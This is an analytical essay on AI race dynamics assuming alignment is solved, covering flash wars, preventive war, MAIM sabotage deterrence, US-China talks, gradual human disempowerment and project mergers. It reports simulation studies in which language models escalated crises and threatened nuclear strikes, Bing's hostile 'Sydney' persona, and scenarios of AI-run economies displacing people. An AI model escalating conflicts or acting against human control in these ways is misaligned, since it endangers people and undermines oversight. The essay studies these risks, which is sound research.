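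In the RAND collection, Brundage describes a possible "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market flash crash, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that they do great damage before anyone understands what is happening. Suppose one country orders its systems to disable any radar that tracks its aircraft, and another orders its systems to fire on anything that attacks its radars. A routine patrol could then start a battle without any system disobeying an order. Governments might even be more willing to give such orders if alignment were free, because they would trust their systems to carry them out.

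Mueller objects that history provides strong evidence that wars don't start by accident. Leaders have usually had time to find out what happened and decide whether to fight. Brundage replies that automation might remove this time. The historical evidence is therefore reassuring about incidents that leave leaders time to decide, such as a collision between two ships, but much less so about exchanges of fire between automated weapons. Governments could preserve this time by requiring human approval before their systems return fire, but a government that expects its rival to fire within seconds will be reluctant to do so.

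### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders might also ask AI for advice but make the decision themselves. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne objects that such studies typically use single decisions or simplified payoffs, which can't show how reputations and threats develop over time.

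Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games covered seven types of crisis, including disputes over resources and fear of a first strike. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action, and the opponent was not told that this was an accident.

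No model gave in or withdrew, even under heavy pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. When threatened, models escalated more often than they complied. Accounts differ on how often the models turned to nuclear weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios. According to Payne's own summary, quoted in *It's so over*, models used tactical nuclear weapons in almost all games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which are aimed at the enemy's homeland, in three-quarters of them. They rarely carried out strategic strikes.

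Deadlines had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models when there was no deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Payne describes one model as seemingly passive in open-ended scenarios but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. This resembles the motive for preventive war, since a state that expects to lose by waiting has more reason to act now.

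The study is weak evidence about real wars. It had no human players for comparison, and every game ended with a winner, so the models may have played to win rather than to avoid disaster. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed. The models it tested are also no longer among the most capable.

The results are hard to apply to free alignment because the models had no leader to obey. An aligned adviser would weigh the risks as its government wanted, so its plans would be cautious if the government was cautious and aggressive if the government would accept almost any loss to win. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation, not who makes launch decisions. If so, what leaders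 ask their AI advisers could matter as much as the advice they get.

### Would faster progress reduce uncertainty?

States can also go to war because they disagree about who would win. Suppose each of two states thinks it has a 60% chance of winning everything in dispute, and each would lose the equivalent of 5% of it by fighting. Each then demands at least 55%, so their demands add up to at least 110%. If each would lose 15% by fighting, each would settle for 45% and they could agree.

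Rendall and colleagues think AI could increase such disagreements. Governments can count a rival's missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure its AI capabilities. One side may also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already hacked its systems. Fearon suggests that the possibility of hacking could make war slightly less likely, because if neither side can be sure that its weapons will work, both will be less eager to start a complicated military operation.

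Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. The United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other. Kreps therefore thinks that moving quickly to AGI could be safer than a long period of uncertainty, if the main governments can observe each other's progress. AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

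This argument relies on openness as well as speed. Kreps assumes that governments can see signs of progress, such as test results and how much computing power developers use. A race gives each side reasons to hide these signs. Kreps acknowledges that the side that reveals more may be at a disadvantage, but suggests that rivals could open up gradually because both want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

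Better information also wouldn't remove the motive for preventive war. In the bargaining model, both states know exactly how far power will shift, and they still fight if the shift is large enough. Openness can prevent an attack by a government that wrongly thinks it is falling behind. But if the government really is falling behind, openness may only make this clearer. Faster progress also leaves less time for a settlement.

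### Taiwan and smaller wars

An AI race might also lead to a war over Taiwan. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from the island, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there turns into war. Fearon argues that the risk of nuclear war grows with how much both sides care about what is at stake. A race would make both sides care more about chips.

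Dependence on chips can also discourage an attack. If China relied on Taiwanese factories, an invasion that stopped production would damage China's own AI industry. Export controls may slow a rival's AI, but they weaken this deterrent, because a country that has already lost access to the best chips has less to lose. If China produced enough chips at home while American companies still depended on Taiwan, a halt in production would hurt the United States more than China.

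Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could reduce this danger by dispersing its missiles and making them mobile, but that takes time. In a longer war, Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to favour defenders, because attackers must expose themselves to cross open ground. A government with an AI advantage might therefore see a brief chance to attack before its opponent adapts.

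Great powers can also get drawn into other countries' wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) divides this path into four parts: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join opposing sides, how often the fighting escalates, and how often leaders fail to defuse it. If leaders defuse 90% of such crises, 10% become great-power wars. If faster weapons reduce that share to 80%, the number of great-power wars doubles.

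During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposing sides in many conflicts without fighting a full-scale war against each other. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to direct communication and to having hours to decide. The superpowers could also deny responsibility for what their allies did. AI could weaken these safeguards, although it could also help governments manage crises. Kempkey and colleagues estimate whether the risk rises, but not by how much, so they don't establish that smaller wars are a major part of the danger from an AI race.

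### Deterrence by sabotage

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises MAIM as a situation in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. A state that expected sabotage would gain little by racing.

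A rival could carry out such a threat in many ways. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and AI researchers as possible targets of preventive attack, and hacking, sabotage, assassination and missiles as possible methods. Protecting all these targets would be expensive, and an attacker could choose any that were left unprotected.

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals recognise a bid for dominance in time. A company training a better commercial model might use the same kind of data centre as a government preparing to dominate the world. A rival government may therefore attack a harmless project if it acts before it is certain, but waiting for certainty may leave it too late to act. Nuclear deterrence allows more delay because a state whose weapons would survive an attack can retaliate afterwards, whereas sabotage has to come before the project succeeds.

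The threat also gives the leading state a reason to hide its computers, move them underground and build spares. Mueller discusses similar measures as ways to deter preventive attacks. If these measures work, they weaken MAIM. Before they are finished, they may provoke the attack they were meant to prevent, because the rival knows sabotage will soon stop working.

Under MAIM, small acts of sabotage could also become routine, whereas nuclear deterrence in the Cold War succeeded without either side using its weapons against the other. If there were one attack a year and each had a 5% chance of starting a war, the chance of war within ten years would be about 40%. A state may also blame the wrong country for an attack, or mistake an ordinary fault for one.

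*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. These measures would reduce what a rival could gain by attacking, but they might also look threatening, since a country whose AI industry is safe from sabotage can pursue dominance with less fear.

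Free alignment weakens one justification for MAIM. If an AI might escape control and harm everyone, a government could claim that sabotaging a rival's project protected both countries. If the AI is sure to obey, sabotage protects only the saboteur, and the rival has more reason to treat it as an act of war.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Such talks could help most with accidents and false alarms. Brundage points out that the superpowers set up a nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them the danger, and warns that a hotline may be too slow for a flash war unless governments prepare in advance. They could, for example, agree that their automated weapons will pause after an unexplained incident until officials have spoken. Brundage also suggests that countries notify each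 other before major model releases, which would make sudden advances less alarming.

The motive for preventive war is harder to remove through dialogue, because the leading state has to convince its rival that it won't exploit its advantage later. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. If alignment is free, a government could order its systems to respect an agreement, but it could later reverse that order. The commitment would be binding only if the rival shared control of the systems or could detect a change in their orders early enough to respond.

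Brundage argues that the United States and China have something to agree on because neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. If alignment is free, they would lose this common interest. They would still both want to avoid an accidental war and, as Fearon notes, to keep terrorists from using AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. But they could agree to reduce those dangers and still race for military advantage.

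To limit that race, each side would have to check what the other was building. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for RAND, argue that AI is poorly suited to traditional arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected. Inspectors would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, for example by requiring different hardware. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would already be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This is plausible for a secret government project with its own data centres, but much less so if the most powerful military system is a modified commercial model, because inspectors would then have to find out what ordinary-looking data centres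 were running and whose orders the systems followed.

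## Can people lose influence to AI systems that all obey their operators?

Inspectors who knew whose orders every AI system followed still wouldn't know how much influence people had over the outcome. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its own society without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't function without human participation. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe and repeat them. If AI does all of this better or more cheaply, that need disappears, even if every system obeys its operator.

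### Economies, states and cultures

For more than a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People can buy what they want mainly because someone pays them to work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI does the work, most people will lose their main source of income, firms will have less reason to produce what people want, and strikes will lose their force. In a mild version, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of a growing economy. In a severe version, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

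Governments have educated their people and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the state has shared oil money widely but gives citizens little say in government. Their situation is close to the mild version of the scenario. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil income doesn't always leave citizens without influence.

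In culture, the argument is about which ideas survive. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems create and spread most ideas, a harmful belief can outlast the people it harms. A good example of the danger that remains when alignment is free is a company that tells its AI to keep people watching, and the AI does so. Kulveit and colleagues give a weaker example, "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can make even other companies' models behave like it. Free alignment would have prevented this, because Microsoft didn't want a hostile chatbot.

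### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture influence one another, so people may not be able to rely on the state to protect the economy or on culture to restrain the state. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades to protect their sales.

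Remedies for one loss of influence can also cause another. If the government replaces lost wages with payments, people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. The tax proposed in *Position* has this weakness because it would fund such support by making the government dependent on AI revenue. Rules against manipulative content would also give the government more power over what people hear.

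*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because culture forms the values people use to govern everything else. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites only a 2014 work on algorithms, which is weak support for such a broad claim.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, asks why the three domains wouldn't instead keep each other healthy, given that they start out in fairly good condition. For example, workers who lose their jobs can still vote for higher taxes on AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that similar incentives to replace people operate in all three domains at once. Their case therefore depends heavily on how strong those incentives are.

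### Two firms and a day's delay

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms without strict human oversight to outcompete firms that keep it. Suppose two suppliers of machine parts have 1,000 customers each and use equally obedient AI to set prices and accept orders. One lets its AI act immediately, while managers at the other review every decision, which adds a day. Each month, 5% of the slower firm's customers move to the faster one.

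| Months | Customers of the firm with review | Customers of the firm without review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 735 | 1,265 |
| 10 | 599 | 1,401 |
| 24 | 292 | 1,708 |

If the slower firm needs 600 customers to cover its costs, it starts losing money in the tenth month. It then has to drop the review or eventually close, and either way nobody in this market checks the AI's decisions any more.

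The customers leave because of the delay, and a more obedient AI wouldn't shorten it, because managers would read no faster. If the firms swapped AI systems, the same firm would still lose. Free alignment makes the review harder to justify, because the review was partly meant to catch an AI disobeying its instructions. Managers could still catch unwise instructions or harm to outsiders, but customers have little reason to accept a delay for that.

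The result depends on how many customers the firm loses because of the delay. If managers reviewed only the most important decisions and the firm lost 0.5% of its customers a month, it would still have about 890 customers after two years. A law that made both firms wait a day would remove the disadvantage.

States face a similar choice, and an AI race between them adds to the pressure from ordinary commercial competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence or economic planning to fall behind countries that give AI more authority. Rival states have no government above them that could make both wait before handing over that authority.

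Dropping the review doesn't by itself leave people powerless, because the firm's owners can still change the AI's instructions, replace the AI or sell the company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change objectives and rules. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

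*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people could become unable to regain their influence. AI-run operations set a pace that only more AI can match, and people forget how to do the work themselves. Eventually, removing AI from essential services would risk collapse. In the example, the supplier's customers might redesign their factories around immediate orders. Restoring the review would then stop production at all of those factories, and the managers who knew how to do the review might have left years ago.

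### Competition without a culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could push people out without any one company or AI being responsible. "Multipolar" means there are several powerful actors rather than one. In Critch's story, companies that automate their management outcompete those that don't. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. They eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

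Critch tells the story in three versions. Managers lose their jobs first in one, engineers in another, and in the third the banks automate to avoid being left behind. All three end the same way because they are driven by competition to produce more. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, aligning one company's AI may do little to change where the economy is heading. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the idea, recommends looking at monopolies, regulation and unions rather than the conduct of particular firms.

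Part of the story fails if alignment is free. In it, the companies' true objectives lie in opaque networks trained for productive business, and their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity. A board with obedient AI could ask what the company was doing and order it to stop. The pressure to automate would remain, but it is much less clear why the owners would let the process continue until everyone died.

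Dan Hendrycks made a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, evolutionary pressures tend to favour selfish species, probably including future AIs, and this may lead to human extinction. An AI that put its own survival above its instructions would be misaligned, so this form of the argument doesn't apply when alignment is free. But selection could also act on how people use AI. If firms that leave people out grow faster and others copy them, the practice spreads even if every AI is obedient.

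How much influence people lose depends on how much keeping them involved puts a firm at a disadvantage. Suppose a firm's growth rate is proportional to the share of its income that it reinvests. By the time a firm that reinvests everything has grown 10,000-fold, one that pays 1% of its income to its owners has grown about 9,100-fold, and one that pays out 20% has grown about 1,600-fold. A firm can therefore support its owners and remain competitive if they take only a small share of its income, but waiting for them to approve every decision might ruin it. This suggests that competition is more likely to remove people from decisions than from ownership.

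### Would owners and voters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues they would still own the capital. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems earn money, governments can tax it at more than 50%. A government could also give everyone a stake in the economy and let them spend only the returns. Competition gives owners no reason to hand over their property, because they can let an obedient AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

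In a comment under the critique, Kulveit replies that property rights depend on the state to enforce them, and that formal rights can outlast real power. For example, British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Monarchs once had a large say in how the money was raised and spent, but now have almost none. Another commenter objects that kings lost their power largely through bloodshed, including the execution of Charles I, rather than gradually and unnoticed.

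The objection about ownership is stronger for rich people than for everyone else. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives on government payments can't replace that income if the payments stop, and can't threaten to strike. Voting might still protect such people, but the government would risk less by ignoring them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* largely agrees. It expects power to concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials, even if none of them sets out to seize it. Its author guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

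### Could aligned AI warn people in time?

The same critique argues that political leaders and heads of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers, who would warn them that they were about to lose power. There are few such people, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. Because the process is gradual, they would also have time to learn from early problems.

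But a warning isn't always enough. The slower supplier already knows why its customers are leaving, and it needs its competitor to accept the same delay. Two firms might agree to this if competition law allows it, but an agreement among hundreds is much harder. One of the paper's co-authors, replying under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that even parties who would all gain from cooperation can disagree about how to divide the gains. Leaders might also knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and an obedient AI adviser could explain the consequences and still carry out the deal.

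People may also not want to hear the warning. The critic tries to construct a version of the scenario in which alignment is solved. In it, users prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering truthful models because the truth makes the companies look bad. Eventually the companies deceive themselves too, and nobody has an AI that would warn them. This could happen even if alignment were free, because the models are doing what those in charge want. The critic finds the scenario coherent but doesn't consider it a major threat, since AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and companies' own employees would want truthful models.

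Some loss of direct control could also be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligned AI might make better decisions than people, who can be selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake. A patient who lets a skilled doctor choose the treatment hasn't lost anything important if they can still refuse it, but delegating to AI is more dangerous if nobody can refuse its decisions.

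### Is this misalignment under another name?

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want, so gradual disempowerment is misalignment by definition. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the more substantial claim that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave some people in power.

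Kulveit replies that this depends on what alignment means. He thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen if alignment means that AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agrees that it would not happen if alignment means that AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection. Free alignment, as defined here, is much closer to the first, weaker meaning.

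Kulveit and the critique's author also disagree about whom the AI would obey. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, with officials merely approving its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. The critique's author asks why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the AI's goals.

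People might notice that they are losing influence but be unable to agree on what to do about it. If a court and a large majority of the legislature must approve any change to the government's AI, a coup is harder, but a minority can also block a correction that most people want. We could call this misalignment of the institution. Making the AI more obedient wouldn't solve it, because the AI already obeys its rules perfectly.

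If alignment is free, it is hard to explain how *everyone* would lose power, because owners and leaders would have the means and a strong motive to keep it. It is much easier to explain how most people would lose it, since those who own little and whose work nobody needs have less to bargain with.

### What would count as evidence?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture and politics, they suggest measuring how much popular content AI creates and how complicated laws become. These measures would show how much people rely on AI, but people can rely heavily on AI and still control it.

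Failed attempts to take back control would be stronger evidence. For example, a government might order companies to restore human review and find that they no longer could. It would also help to know whether governments become less responsive as they collect less tax from workers, and whether firms that keep human review lose customers. If they don't, the argument is much weaker.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models. It focuses on whether individuals perceive reality accurately and act on their own values, and acknowledges that people can do both while living in a world at odds with those values. It therefore tells us more about AI's influence on individuals than about whether people are losing control of institutions. It also argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI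 alone. Early losses might then look like ordinary inequality between workers.

The forecasts also assume that AI will keep improving without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes in its criticism of both this scenario and Kasirzadeh's accumulative one. If AI stopped improving before it could do most jobs, firms and governments would still need people.

With so little evidence, estimates vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which Critch gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result, whereas *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers other dangers far more likely if alignment is solved. Neither estimate comes from data. Labour's share of the US economy was stable when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, which suggests that people's work was still essential. But in a simplified model they present, wages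 rise for a while before collapsing, so even rising wages wouldn't show that people were safe.

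## Would less racing reduce these harms?

Firms could replace their workers with AI, and governments could replace their officials, even if nobody were racing to build it. We can blame a race only for the harm that would have been prevented, postponed or made less likely if AI had still arrived, but later and with less competition.

Suppose a capability that makes devastating cyberattacks possible arrives in two years with a race and in four years without one, and society starts preparing its defences now. How much the race matters depends on how long the defences take:

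| Time needed for defences | Period without defences, with a race | Period without defences, without a race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | None |
| 3 years | 1 year | None |
| 6 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Nobody ever builds them | Permanent | Permanent, but starts two years later |

Avoiding the race gives people two more years to build defences before the capability arrives. This removes the danger entirely if defences take three years to build, and halves the dangerous period if they take six. If nobody ever builds them, or if people always wait until a year before the capability arrives to start, slower progress only postpones the danger.

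### Four features of a race

"Less racing" could mean slower progress in capabilities, a bigger lead for the front-runner, fewer rivals, or a smaller prize, meaning that the winner gains less over everyone else. For each harm that remains when alignment is free, the table gives the feature of the race that contributes most to it and the likely effect of each change. The entries are judgements based on how each harm comes about, not measurements.

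| Harm | Main driver | Slower progress | Larger lead | Fewer rivals | Smaller prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to govern and adapt | Speed | Helps | Helps if the leader slows down | Helps if the remaining rivals slow down | Helps |
| Lasting concentration of power | Size of the prize | Helps | Hurts | Hurts | Helps |
| Wider access to dangerous capabilities | Number of rivals | Helps | Helps | Helps | Unclear |
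| War between states | Size of the prize | Helps | Hurts | Unclear | Helps |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Closeness of rivals | Postpones it | Helps | Helps | Little effect |

A larger lead helps people keep their influence because a firm far ahead of its competitors has time to have managers review the AI's decisions. But it also makes war more likely, because a state that is falling far behind has more to lose by waiting. A smaller prize has an unclear effect on access, since developers would be under less pressure to loosen their limits to win but would also have less reason to keep their models secret.

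Slower progress and a smaller prize are the only two of the four changes that don't make any of the five harms worse. Many popular remedies rely on the other two.

### Merging projects

Merging AI developers is the most direct way to reduce the number of rivals. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought examines a merger of all Western AGI development. It expects this to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down without a merger. Separate companies also have some reasons to compete on safety, such as looking more responsible than their rivals.

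The effect of merging Western projects on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen its lead, which would let it slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal Western models or blockade Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged Western project. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically difficult to slow down, even with a comfortable lead.

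A merger would also concentrate power. If a company has given its model secret instructions, its competitors have the expertise to find them and a commercial reason to expose them. After a merger, few people outside the project would have either. Without competitors, the project could also keep its best systems for itself and the government. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and restricting the project's right to lobby or invest in the media. But a company with competitors has to serve its customers to survive, whereas a monopoly has to do so only while the rules require it, and the government can change the rules.

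Merging projects might make theft harder, because attackers would have fewer targets. If three separate projects each have a 20% chance of losing a model to thieves, the chance that at least one does is about 49%. A single project would still be safer if greater effort by attackers doubled its risk to 40%, but not if it tripled the risk to 60%. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep models away from criminals than from China, which has more skill and would have an even stronger motive to steal them.

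Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it considers the question very uncertain. Free alignment strengthens this conclusion. Developers would no longer need the extra time that less racing gives them to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but a merger would still make a coup easier.

### Keeping a lead and restricting access

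A developer with no close rival can wait before going further. When alignment is free, it doesn't need that time to align its systems, so it could wait for laws, defences and public debate. These take longer than technical precautions, so a lead that is long enough for the precautions can still be much too short for governing. American models have been ahead of Chinese ones by an average of seven months. If the United States paused with that lead while legislators worked on a law that took 24 months, China would catch up 17 months before the law was ready.

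The leader also has to build its lead before it can use that lead to slow down. One idea, which Forethought calls somewhat paradoxical, is that speeding up American development could reduce racing, because a bigger lead would let the United States go more slowly later. Chinese officials could not easily tell this plan from an attempt to dominate them. They might speed up in response, or attack if they expected to fall far enough behind.

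Restricting access to models keeps dangerous capabilities from criminals, but also from courts, journalists and small countries that might use AI to check more powerful actors. A developer can offer supervised access instead of publishing a model, but it can then cut customers off. A legislature shouldn't rely on such access to investigate the government if the government can shut it off.

Giving independent institutions their own copies might be safer, but if 20 institutions each have a 2% chance per year of having theirs stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 33%.

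The conflict is smaller for some capabilities than others. A court needs AI that can read a ministry's records but doesn't need AI that can design a biological virus, so a government could restrict virus design without weakening the court. Hacking is harder to restrict this way because people who repair software need much the same skills as people who attack it.

### Making victory worth less

A smaller prize reduces the danger of war and of lasting dominance without requiring anyone to be far ahead. Sharing the benefits of AI is one way to shrink it. In the small game used earlier, when the risk of disaster is zero, a state gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if both states hold back. If the winner had to give the loser more than 1 of its 4, racing alone would earn it less than 3, so two states that trusted each other would hold back. But if the transfer were less than 2, a state that expected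 its rival to race would still race, because the state could get 2 by racing too.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project that would also benefit countries outside it, giving them less reason to race, steal models or neglect safety. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, and its rules would have to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. In a podcast, researchers at Forethought discuss a project modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in the 1960s. Such a project would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon.

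A monopoly shared by many governments is still a monopoly. The podcast also covers whether the first AGI developer could become a de facto world government. Much depends on how firmly the rules bind the leading state, which could win the race and then break a promise to share. To guard against this, the other members might insist on hosting some of the computers or on approving any change to the systems' instructions. The leading state would still have to agree to these terms.

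An agreement to pace development slows it without increasing any developer's lead or removing competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if developers lose more by breaking an agreement than by keeping it, caution becomes a competitive advantage. For example, if inspectors detect 40% of speed limit violations, then to deter violations, the penalty has to be more than 2.5 times what a developer gains from one. If a violation could bring world domination, there might be no penalty large enough, and perhaps nobody could impose one on the winner. Pacing is therefore easier to enforce if the prize is smaller.

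Detecting violations of a speed limit on AI is also a serious problem. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares such a limit with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

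### The case for racing

People who want their country to race usually grant that AI is risky, but think losing would be worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the same. They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and thought China could still win.

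Anthropic still argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. It thinks they have a substantial lead in computing power, partly thanks to export controls, and should not make it easier for China to catch up.

The other main argument for racing is that delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths.

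Slowing down might still save lives. Counting only deaths, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed 100 million people by more than six percentage points. For a catastrophe that killed eight billion, a cut of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. The argument that slowing down delays AI's benefits is therefore much stronger against people who fear a bad pandemic than against people who fear extinction, and free alignment removes one of the main routes to extinction. But a count of deaths leaves out the harm of a lasting dictatorship. Also, if clinical trials were already holding up cures, slowing AI research by a year would delay those cures by less than a year.

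Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the fear of losing mainly by arguing that a state that races makes its rivals more likely to race too. Its racing gives them a reason to fear that it will dominate them, and may wrongly convince them that mutual restraint is impossible.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the rival reacts. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of winning if both states race and an 80% chance if only the rival races.

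| How the rival reacts | Chance the rival wins if you hold back | Chance the rival wins if you race |
|---|---|---|
| Races with 90% probability whatever you do | 72% | 27% |
| Races with 90% probability if you race, 40% if you don't | 32% | 27% |

Racing greatly reduces the risk of losing if the rival is almost certain to race anyway. But if the rival reacts strongly to the other side's decision to race, racing reduces that risk by only five percentage points and creates a two-sided race that would not otherwise have happened.

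The evidence that China is not already racing is therefore important. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that a real race would involve far more government investment, less movement of talent between countries and fewer open-weight models. They cite a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the available evidence about investment suggested a race to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. But a secret project would leave little public evidence, and Chinese leaders might change their minds.

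Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. Their reply is strongest early on, when each side might still change its plans if the other held back. Later, either side may have invested too much or become too suspicious to do so.

### What the 2026 calls to slow down were about

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI down. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

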